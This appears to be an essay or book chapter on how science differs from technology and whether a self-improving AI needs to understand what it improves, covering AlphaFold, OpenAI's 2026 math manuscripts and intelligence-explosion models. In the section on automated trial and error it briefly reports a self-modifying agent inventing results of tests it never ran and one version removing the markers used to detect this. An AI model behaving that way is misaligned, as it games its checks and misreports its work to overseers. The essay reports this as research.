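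In *Technology as Applied Science* (1966), the philosopher Mario Bunge made much the same distinction as Mokyr later did. He separated laws, which are true or false, from rules, which are effective or ineffective. For example, one law is that iron loses its magnetism above about 770°C, and the matching rule is to heat iron above that temperature to demagnetize it. The law explains why the rule works, but a rule that works doesn't prove the theory behind it. For example, sailors can find their position from the stars by assuming that the sky is a sphere turning around the Earth. Bunge also used "applied science" more broadly than his title suggests, to include theories about how people should organize their work, such as airline scheduling, which use the methods of science but hardly any of its findings.

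Henryk Skolimowski, another philosopher, replied in the same year that technology is not a branch of science and needs its own measure of progress. In *The Structure of Thinking in Technology*, he argued that scientists investigate the world as it is, while engineers make things that don't yet exist. Technology progresses when people can make better objects of a given kind, or make them faster or more cheaply. What counts as better depends on the field, since surveyors want accuracy, civil engineers want durability, and mechanical engineers want efficiency. Builders who learn to make a bridge last 200 years instead of 100 have made technological progress even if nobody has learned any new physics. Scientific progress, such as a better theory of why metal cracks, need not change any bridge.

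Skolimowski's measure works well for Moore's law and for the duty of steam engines. It works less well when an invention creates a new kind of object, since a telephone is not simply a better telegraph. But he and Bunge argue reasonably that whether a claim is true and whether a machine is good are different questions.

### Objections from history

The historian Derek de Solla Price thought the linear model usually had the order backwards. In a passage that Basnet and Magee quote, he wrote that scientific revolutions came more often from applying technology to science than from "putting on a new thinking cap". For example, craftsmen had been grinding lenses for spectacles since the thirteenth century, and Galileo used a telescope to discover four moons of Jupiter in 1610, about a decade before Willebrord Snell worked out the law by which glass bends light.

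Price's argument supports Kurzweil's expectation that better instruments will speed up science. But people still have to interpret what they see through an instrument. The English mathematician Thomas Harriot drew the Moon through a telescope several months before Galileo did. His drawing shows a ragged line between light and dark, but he seems not to have recognized that mountains made it ragged until he read Galileo.

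Edwin Layton, a historian of engineering, objected to the idea that engineers get their knowledge from scientists. In *Mirror-Image Twins* (1971), he argued that American engineers of the nineteenth century built up a body of knowledge of their own, with their own journals, experiments and theories. The theory of beams shows the kind of knowledge he meant. If a beam of length L rests on supports at both ends and carries a weight W in the middle, it sags by

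W × L³ ÷ (48 × E × I),

where E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. For a rectangle, I is width × depth³ ÷ 12. A plank 20 centimetres wide and 5 thick therefore sags only a sixteenth as much if the builder turns it on its edge.

This formula predicts the effects of changes nobody has tried, so it provides understanding in the strict sense, even though it doesn't refer to atoms and engineers use it mainly for things people build. It is best described as science done by engineers. Layton's argument refutes the assumption that science is whatever scientists do, but knowing how a beam bends is still different from being able to build one.

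How much credit science deserves for an invention also depends on how far back one looks. In the 1960s the US Defense Department's Project Hindsight traced about 700 advances behind 20 weapons systems, going back roughly 20 years. It classed 91% as technology and 9% as science, and only 0.3% came from basic research with no use in mind. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then sponsored a study called TRACES. It went back about 50 years from five inventions, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, and attributed about 70% of the key events to research with no product in view. Each result suited the agency that sponsored it, but both may be right for the period covered.

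The economist Nathan Rosenberg added that technology often determines which problems scientists work on. One of his examples in *How Exogenous Is Science?* (1982) is Karl Jansky, whom Bell Laboratories asked in the early 1930s to find the source of static on transatlantic telephone calls. Part of the static was a steady hiss that peaked about four minutes earlier each day. The stars return to the same place in the sky every 23 hours and 56 minutes, so Jansky concluded that the hiss came from beyond the solar system. Radio astronomy grew out of this finding. Rosenberg also pointed out that few universities taught the physics of solids before the transistor, and that many did afterwards because industry wanted it.

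If Rosenberg is right, the speed of a science depends partly on how much people want the technology it supports. A company that needed a theory of cognition could pay thousands of people to look for one. This weakens Allen and Greaves's argument a little, though money may not help much if the complexity brake is strong.

The political scientist Donald Stokes thought Bush had made a simpler mistake by treating the search for understanding and the search for uses as opposites. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he treated them as separate goals, so research could pursue either, both or neither.

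| | No practical use in mind | A practical use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks understanding** | Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur on fermentation and disease |
| **Does not seek understanding** | A bird-watcher recording the markings of each species | Thomas Edison on the electric light |

In 1856 a manufacturer in Lille asked Pasteur why his beet alcohol was going sour. Pasteur went on to show that living microbes cause fermentation, and later that gentle heating keeps wine from spoiling. Edison, by contrast, noticed in the 1880s that a current could cross the vacuum inside his lamps. He patented a use for the effect and left others to explain it.

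Stokes classified research by what people hope to get from it. His table makes it hard to sort laboratories or budgets into science and technology, since Pasteur's would belong to both. But Pasteur's results are easier to sort, because one is a fact about nature (microbes cause fermentation) and the other is a method (heating wine to preserve it), though he found both in the same work.

### Counting the links between patents and papers

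In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones tested how far apart science and technology are in practice by mapping the citations among 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. As Clancy explains, a patent that cites a scientific article is at distance 1 from science. A patent that cites no article but cites a patent at distance 1 is at distance 2, and so on. If a patent for a folding bicycle cites only a patent for a light alloy, which cites a paper on metals, the bicycle patent is at distance 2. Ahmadpoor and Jones measured papers the same way, by the shortest chain of citations from a later patent.

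"The Dual Frontier", a 2017 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, found chains of citations connecting 61% of patents to earlier scientific papers, and 80% of papers cited at least once to later patents. One of the two researchers told Kellogg Insight that the interaction was much more widespread than he had expected. Linked patents were typically two to four citation steps from the nearest paper, and linked papers were typically the same distance from the nearest patent. Patents in molecular biology were close to science, while patents for chairs were far from it. Among papers, those in nanotechnology and computer science were close to patents, and those in pure mathematics were far from them.

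Two to four steps is less close than it may sound, because chains of citations spread quickly. If every patent cited ten others with no overlap, a search four steps back would cover 10,000 patents, and it would be surprising if none of them cited a paper. The 39% of patents with no chain at all are therefore more striking. Some of them may have had a link that the data missed, because Ahmadpoor and Jones could follow the citations only in patents granted since 1976.

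A citation also does not prove that the inventor used the science. Patents cite earlier work mainly to establish what is legally new about an invention, and lawyers and patent examiners add many of the references. An inventor may never have read a paper that the patent cites, and may have learned something essential from a colleague without citing anyone. The cited paper may not explain anything about nature, since scientists also publish data and descriptions of instruments. Or it may explain an older invention, as the papers on IBM's copper additives did.

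Research on innovation relies heavily on this sort of evidence. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 11 of the 15 most relevant articles on innovation since 2010 in *Management Science*, a leading journal, used patents. Watzinger and Schnitzer, whose work Clancy describes, found that patents closer to science tend to be more valuable. Their finding agrees with Fleming and Sorenson's results and raises the same doubt about whether the science or the money made the difference. The citations are good evidence that science and technology are in constant contact, but poor evidence of which one leads.

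### A telescope that multiplies data

A better telescope or DNA sequencer is an advance in technology by Skolimowski's measure, since it does the same job faster or more accurately. Its results are harder to classify. When the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first images in June 2025, its astronomers had found 2,104 new asteroids in about ten hours of observations. Each discovery added a fact about nature, so this was scientific progress, but astronomers did not learn 2,104 times as much as they would have from one asteroid.

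How much scientists gain from more data depends on what they want to learn. Suppose the amount of data doubles every year.

| What scientists want | What they get |
|---|---|
| More objects of a known kind | Twice as many every year |
| A more precise average | Half the error every two years, because the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data |
| New kinds of object, each ten times rarer than the last | One new kind about every 3.3 years |
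| An explanation | No fixed relation |

In the row on new kinds of object, exponential growth in data produces linear growth in discoveries. Linden and Kurzweil could both be right about such a field, because Kurzweil would be plotting the data and Linden would be counting the discoveries. But in the row on precision, precision still grows exponentially, at half the rate of the data. So the critics cannot assume that exponential growth in data always produces only linear growth in results.

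The ability to read genomes can improve much faster than the understanding of them. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, so the cost halved about every 14 months. Yet when a laboratory finds an unfamiliar variant in a gene linked to cancer, it often has to report that the variant is "of uncertain significance". The sequencer has read the DNA correctly, but nobody can tell the patient whether the variant is dangerous. The machine is technology and the sequence it produces is science, but neither provides the understanding of the gene that the patient needs.

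### AlphaFold and the protein-folding problem

Biologists used to treat two questions as one protein-folding problem: what shape a given chain of amino acids ends up in, and how it gets there. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot fold by trying every shape in turn. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, it would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

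AlphaFold 2 often predicts a protein's final shape very well, but it does little to answer Levinthal's question of how the protein finds that shape so quickly. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times as many as the roughly 170,000 laboratory structures used to train AlphaFold. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is. In the first set of predictions for human proteins, only 58% of the amino acids had positions rated as confident.

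AlphaFold is technology, but its reliable predictions add to science as measurements do, because they are true statements about what proteins look like. It is less clear whether AlphaFold provides understanding. It can predict the shapes of chains that nobody has examined, but it has trouble with small changes. Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters reported in 2022 that when they gave it proteins with single mutations known to disrupt their structure, it predicted the normal structure. A biologist who understood why a protein held together should have expected the mutation to disrupt it.

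Predictions without explanations can still help people find explanations. In 2024 Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna used AlphaFold to look for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. It predicted that a little-known protein, Tmem81, joins two others on the sperm to form a binding site for an egg protein. The group's experiments on fish and mice then showed that males without Tmem81 were infertile. Together, the prediction and the experiments explained a step in fertilization that had puzzled biologists for years.

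### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased AI model. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and they form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

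Some mathematicians were astonished by the results. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as writing that a person who had proved one of them, on the Riemann hypothesis, would have won an instant Fields Medal. But OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

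Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. By late November, about 42% of the main results had such a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but thought some without a Lean proof would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

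Even a successful check in Lean may not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The expression

x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof of this, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that gives −1, but the true value is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, to translate their proof into Lean. It produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had confirmed the theorem, but anyone who took this as a check of the written argument would have been wrong.

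Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At one point the written proof states that four extra derivatives are enough to control a quantity, but the nearest Lean theorem needs five. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

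Mathematicians also had trouble reading the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Opinions still differed in November. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better. The mathematicians expected that understanding all the material could take months or years.

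The model is clearly technology. A theorem is new scientific, or at least mathematical, knowledge once Lean has accepted a proof and people have checked that the theorem's statement means what they think it means. An unchecked manuscript is a claim that may become knowledge. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, which makes them similar to a sequencer's output.

But knowing that a theorem is true is different from understanding it. A mathematician who understands a theorem can usually say what will happen if one of its conditions changes. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Most mathematicians came to accept the result, but the long list of cases did little to explain why four colours were enough. William Thurston later wrote that the controversy reflected a wish to understand the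 proof as well as to know that the theorem is true. The OpenAI manuscripts raise the same difficulty hundreds of times.

Outsiders can verify part of the science here before they can verify the technology, because the claims about the model are harder to check than many of the theorems. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve.

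That depends on OpenAI publishing the proofs. On 26 October it said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem, in 1,147 pages. It gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Other people can't add the proof to what they know until they can read it.

### Does AI speed up science or only its output?

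In *Slopocalypse*, his name for OpenAI's release, the physicist Peter Woit argued that solving problems is a proxy for what really matters in mathematics, which is new understanding. The proxy used to be fairly good because a person could seldom solve a hard problem without understanding something new. It becomes much worse when a model can produce solutions that nobody understands.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warned that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand more than they do. They may also believe that AI has no point of view, or that they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those suited to AI. Scientists could then "produce more but understand less". Psychologists have good evidence that people tend to overestimate their understanding of everyday things,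 such as a zip or a flush toilet, until someone asks them to explain how they work. But Messeri and Crockett were describing a risk, and they did not measure whether AI had made scientists understand less.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) that AI could slow scientific progress. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, doubling every 13 years, but they found no sign that progress had accelerated to match. They compared using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the delay. They also thought AI could keep researchers working on a bad theory. For example, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could improve their predictions by adding circles to the planets' orbits, and AI would have helped them add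 more.

The 722 manuscripts show what such a bottleneck might look like. At three hours each, 372 results take about 1,100 hours of computation, or 47 days. If the failed problems took as long, the total is about 500 days, and many copies of a model can run at once. If a specialist needs two weeks to check each manuscript, the checking takes about 28 years of one person's work. Two weeks is only a guess, and Lean can do part of the checking. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports a similar view from the group of mathematicians advising OpenAI, who said that publication was the start of a process and that people still need time to understand the work and fit it into what they already know.

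In the largest study so far, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and the scientists doing it engaged with one another's work 22% less. The researchers concluded that AI helps individual careers while narrowing science as a whole.

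This supports Messeri and Crockett, though not very strongly. Ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, in which case AI did not cause all of their extra papers. A 5% narrower range of topics is also a small loss if scientists learn much more about the topics that remain. Most of the papers in the study date from before language models could do much research, so it provides little evidence about systems like OpenAI's.

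In a study of 2.1 million preprints, published in *Science* in December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that scientists posted between about a third and 60% more papers, depending on the archive, after they began writing with language models. They also found that polished writing had become a worse guide to quality for editors and readers who used it to decide what deserved their time. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among those written with it.

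People more hopeful about AI point to biologists' use of AlphaFold. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new protein structures from laboratory experiments, and that these structures tended to be less like the known ones. If that is right, AI broadened research by leading biologists to do more experiments on less familiar proteins. However, Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaFold, has publicized the study, and keener laboratories may again have adopted the tool first.

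Dario Amodei offered a bolder reply in October 2024. He expected AI to do all of a biologist's job, including designing experiments and inventing methods, and to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 or 10. On this view, AI would also take over the checking and explaining, so that work would speed up too. That might happen, since a model that can write a proof in Lean is already doing some of the checking. But Amodei accepted that experiments on cells and people would still take time, and critics can fairly ask for an example of AI making a confusing field clearer.

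So far AI has increased the output of science, and in a few cases it has helped scientists explain a phenomenon, such as fertilization. Nobody has shown that AI is slowing science down. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a way to measure progress to show that, and they agree that every available measure has serious faults.

### If the line is a matter of degree

Allen and Greaves compared fast technology with slow science, but some parts of scientific work move faster than others. Better instruments speed up data collection, and computers speed up proof checking. Working out why something happens seems to have sped up much less. Kurzweil is therefore right that some of science can improve at the pace of technology, but he wrongly assumes that the rest will keep up.

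Suppose researchers take two years to build an instrument, one year to collect data with it, and three years to understand the data well enough to design the next instrument. If engineers cut the time for building and collecting to almost nothing, each cycle takes about three years instead of six. Progress doubles in speed, but it can't get much faster than that unless people or machines also get faster at understanding the data.

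Engineers can sometimes make progress without first explaining why something works. AlphaFold's developers did so because they had thousands of known structures to learn from, and because other biologists could test its predictions against new ones. When a model writes a proof in Lean, the software can check it within minutes. But a company with a promising drug for Alzheimer's disease has to wait years to see whether it helps patients, so each wrong guess is very expensive and a good explanation would be far more valuable.

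A critic of the singularity therefore has to name a specific thing engineers need to know and explain why data and testing can't replace that knowledge. Timothy Lee did this for brain emulation when he asked how anyone would know which details of a neuron to copy. Allen and Greaves named the science of cognition as a whole, but the builders of language models have since managed without most of it.

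## Whether self-improving AI needs to understand what it improves

People built language models without a science of cognition, but an intelligence explosion would require those models to build better ones. I. J. Good expected machines to do this. But if people make an AI by a process they don't understand, a more intelligent AI may not know how to improve on it either.

### Where Good's argument relies on understanding

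Good's argument has five steps:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses them at every intellectual task.
2. Designing such machines is an intellectual task.
3. So the machine will be a better designer than the people who built it, and will be able to design a better machine than itself.
4. Each new machine will do the same, with gains that don't shrink too fast and delays that don't grow too long.
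5. So machine intelligence will explode.

The third step follows only if people designed the first machine, since a better designer should then be able to produce a better design. If they found it largely by luck, as a prospector might find a gold nugget, the machine's greater intelligence won't lead it to a better design unless it can also learn the science that explains why the first one worked.

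The fourth step is an assumption about rates. It could be false even if every machine understood itself perfectly, because the remaining improvements might be small or slow to make.

### Methods that people can extend

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers addressed the gap in the third step. He called a method of building intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce something more intelligent. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since parents who get better at it don't have more intelligent children. Chalmers thought machine learning and artificial evolution would probably be extendible but was less sure about brain emulation.

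Engineers who copied a researcher's brain without knowing how it thinks could still run a thousand copies at ten times normal speed. Each copy would do ten years' work in one, but none would be cleverer than the original. To make a cleverer one, the engineers would have to change the brain itself. They could save a copy, alter it, test it and go back to the saved version if it got worse, although doing this to something that may be a person raises ethical problems. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that the first improvements to a copied brain might come quickly, but notes that even Nick Bostrom, who expects an intelligence explosion, concedes that they could soon run into diminishing returns.

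Artificial evolution is easier to extend, because people can run it for longer with a larger population. But selection only improves what the test rewards. If programs evolve by playing a game and the best already win every time, a cleverer program can't score higher, so somebody has to invent a harder test.

Larger training runs are the clearest example of a method that people can extend without understanding what it produces. Developers have made language models much more capable by adding parameters, text and computation, although under the scaling laws each further gain requires far more resources than the last.

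This sort of extension doesn't close Good's loop, however, because a company with enough money can train a larger model whether or not its last one was good at AI research. An intelligence explosion requires the model's own intelligence to bring the next improvement sooner, for example by finding a better way to train or a better use for the same chips.

### Insight and recursion

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this in blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, local jump in an AI's ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition, in which the jump takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

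Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year gives an owner who spends the money $30 after three years, and the total grows in a straight line. If he buys more bonds with the interest, the total grows exponentially. In symbols, he replaced

y = m × t with dy/dt = m × y.

Natural selection had improved brains, and brains had improved technology, but technology had not yet redesigned brains. An AI that rewrote itself would close this loop. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could solve the resulting equations. He expected self-improvement either to halt quickly or to explode, because steady progress at a human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

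One of his examples of a quick halt is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose that it speeds itself up by 20% and uses the time saved to look for more improvements. If the gains are proportional, its total speedup rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. In general, if each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

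times the first one. With k = 0.2 the total is 1.25, and with k = 0.9 it is 10. Only if k reaches 1 does the total have no limit.

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, came closer. It used rules of thumb to solve problems, and some of its rules could modify other rules, including themselves. It won a tournament of the war game Traveller without having played a person before. But its changes to its own rules soon stopped leading to further useful changes, even with Lenat helping to remove the bad ones. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. He expected the real explosion when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the textbook.

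Yudkowsky used chess to illustrate the value of insight. The computer Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions, while Garry Kasparov relied on regularities he had learned. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned such regularities by playing against itself. It beat the leading program, Stockfish, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. So an AI may acquire something like insight through trial and error, and the contrast between the two is less sharp than Yudkowsky supposed.

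Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a head start of many years and a plan for improving its own tools, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became especially productive. Hanson concluded that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, usually from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse helps with only a small part of designing a better mouse, so k was well below 1.

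Hanson also objected that innovations have often led to new ways of innovating, so self-improving AI isn't obviously unique. In a later statement that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson said that believers in the intelligence explosion assume there is a very powerful innovation in AI architecture still to be discovered.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also interpret human evolution differently. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement in our ancestors' brains had led to another, for example when the ability to model other minds helped them model their own. He pointed out that our brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and concluded that evolution had not met diminishing returns in improving brains by the time it produced us. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports Hanson's view that several modest changes to the brain made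 language and culture possible. If he is right, much of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from knowledge that many people built up together, and a single clever machine might not have the same advantage over us.

Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of large single innovations could change his mind, and there is now a fairly good one. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied why AI developers needed so much less computation in 2023 than in 2012 to reach a given level of performance. They attributed most of the gain they could explain to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Their finding supports Yudkowsky's view of innovation. But the transformer's inventors published it in 2017 and other developers copied it, as Hanson expected.

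### Improving by automated trial and error

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. It would understand its own improvements in the strictest sense, but such proofs are so hard to find that nobody has built a useful version.

In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement to prove that a change would help. Their Darwin Gödel Machine was a language model with a set of programming tools. It repeatedly changed the code of its own tools, tested each new version on programming problems and kept an archive of the versions that worked. Over 80 rounds its score on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. The process used no theory of why a change would help, much like that of chemists who make a better painkiller by swapping parts of a molecule.

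The underlying model stayed the same throughout, which probably limits how far the method can go. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), thinks that an agent that keeps redesigning only its own tools is very unlikely to take off. The experiment also showed that the method depends heavily on how versions are scored. To stop the system from inventing the results of tests it had never run, the researchers rewarded versions that did this less. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the invented results.

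Google DeepMind applied a similar search to the training of large models. Its AlphaEvolve system, also from 2025, used language models to propose changes to programs and kept those that scored well. It made an important step in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. Here AI did improve the process that makes it, but k was far below 1.

Human designers of AI often improve it without understanding why a change works. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tested several versions of one of its layers and found some that worked better. He offered no explanation and credited their success to "divine benevolence". Many leading models have since used one of these versions. If people can improve AI this way, an AI presumably can too, provided it has enough computing power to test its ideas.

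### When gains outrun difficulty

Whether such improvement speeds up or fizzles out depends on two quantities. One is how much faster a more capable AI does research, and the other is how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose that every doubling of ability doubles the speed of research. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × (rise in difficulty ÷ 2).

Ord gives the general form, which comes from the economics of growth. If A is the AI's ability, measured by how efficiently it uses computing power,

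rate of improvement = constant × A^(1 + λ − β).

λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

In the table below, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. The last two rows assume that half of that year is spent on thinking, which speeds up as the AI improves, and half on experiments, which depend on the number of chips.

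| Assumptions | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 1.5 times as hard as the last | 12, 9, 6.8 | 3.8 years |
| Each is twice as hard | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| Each is 3 times as hard | 12, 18, 27 | 113 years |
| 1.5 times as hard, with a fixed number of chips for experiments | 12, 13.5, 16.9 | 59 years |
| 1.5 times as hard, with 1.5 times as many chips for each new doubling | 12, 10.5, 9.4 | 6.9 years |

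Ten doublings multiply ability by about 1,000, and they take either four years or more than a century, depending on a modest change in difficulty. The supply of chips matters almost as much. If the number of chips is fixed, a process that would have exploded slows down, because the AI spends more and more of its time waiting for experimental results. To keep the experiments at six months per doubling, the company would need 38 times as many chips by the tenth doubling as at the start.

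Understanding can substitute for extra chips, as it did when theorists showed engineers how to tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. If each doubling of ability also halved the computation the AI needed to learn the same amount, the fourth row of the table would match the first.

An AI without any understanding would do much worse. In McNerney and colleagues' model of blind search, each halving of a product's cost takes twice as much work as the last if its parts are nearly independent, and eight times as much if the design complexity is 3. If halving the cost of running an AI lets its owner run twice as many AI researchers, a blind search through independent parts would follow the second row and improve at a steady exponential rate. At a design complexity of 3, the first halving might take one year, the next four and the one after that sixteen. Blind search therefore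 wouldn't lead to an explosion under these assumptions, but real AI systems don't search blindly, since they are trained on what people have written about machine learning.

Ord adds that even the first row can't continue indefinitely. It fits infinitely many doublings into 48 months, but each round of designing, training and testing a successor takes an AI some minimum time. He shows that ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of a round shrinks towards zero. If rounds stop getting shorter and each one multiplies ability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, though faster than before.

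### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind. Chalmers had in mind a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse, and Thorstad says that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. He warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026, but the population is only a little over 8 billion.

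Chalmers offered thin evidence for his claim that a gain in intelligence leads to at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would not have. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Turing may also have had a special talent for designing machines, since many equally intelligent people didn't invent computers.

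Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He also cites the 18-fold rise in the research needed to sustain Moore's law.

However, the table shows that ideas can get harder to find while progress accelerates, provided that research speeds up by more. The 18-fold rise came over about 21 doublings, so each doubling made the next only about 14% harder. Acceleration would stop only if each doubling were at least twice as hard as the last. This comparison makes an explosion look more likely than it should, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make its designers twice as productive, and a new chip factory takes years to build whoever designs the chips. Still, the history of Moore's law alone isn't much evidence against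 an intelligence explosion.

His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. The slow part might be running experiments, supplying electricity or building factories. He also notes that physical limits will eventually stop any growth. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks the limits may lie far above the level of the human brain, in which case they wouldn't prevent an explosion that mattered to us.

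Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that the chess example is weak because chess ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds, and neither measure is clearly the right one.

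People who predict an explosion face the same difficulty, since they can't show that intelligence is growing exponentially without choosing a scale. A more useful measure for Good's argument is how much sooner each AI makes the next one possible. There was little evidence about this when Thorstad published his paper in 2024.

### AI research by AI in 2026

Much of the newer evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing how capable its Claude models are. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. Anthropic also wrote that its models could not yet design their own successors without people, and might never do so. According to the newsletter *6/4*, Claude was writing 80% of the company's new code, and each engineer was contributing eight times as much code as before 2025.

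One of Anthropic's tests measures automated trial and error almost directly. The company gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

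This is impressive, but the task suits trial and error unusually well. Someone else has chosen the goal, progress can be measured by timing the code, and each attempt takes little effort. The speedup also depends on how slow the code was to begin with. Engineers have already spent years speeding up the code that trains the largest models, so there is probably much less to gain there.

Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. The two findings are compatible, because faster code speeds up only the part of research that consists of running code. Even if AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only a third faster.

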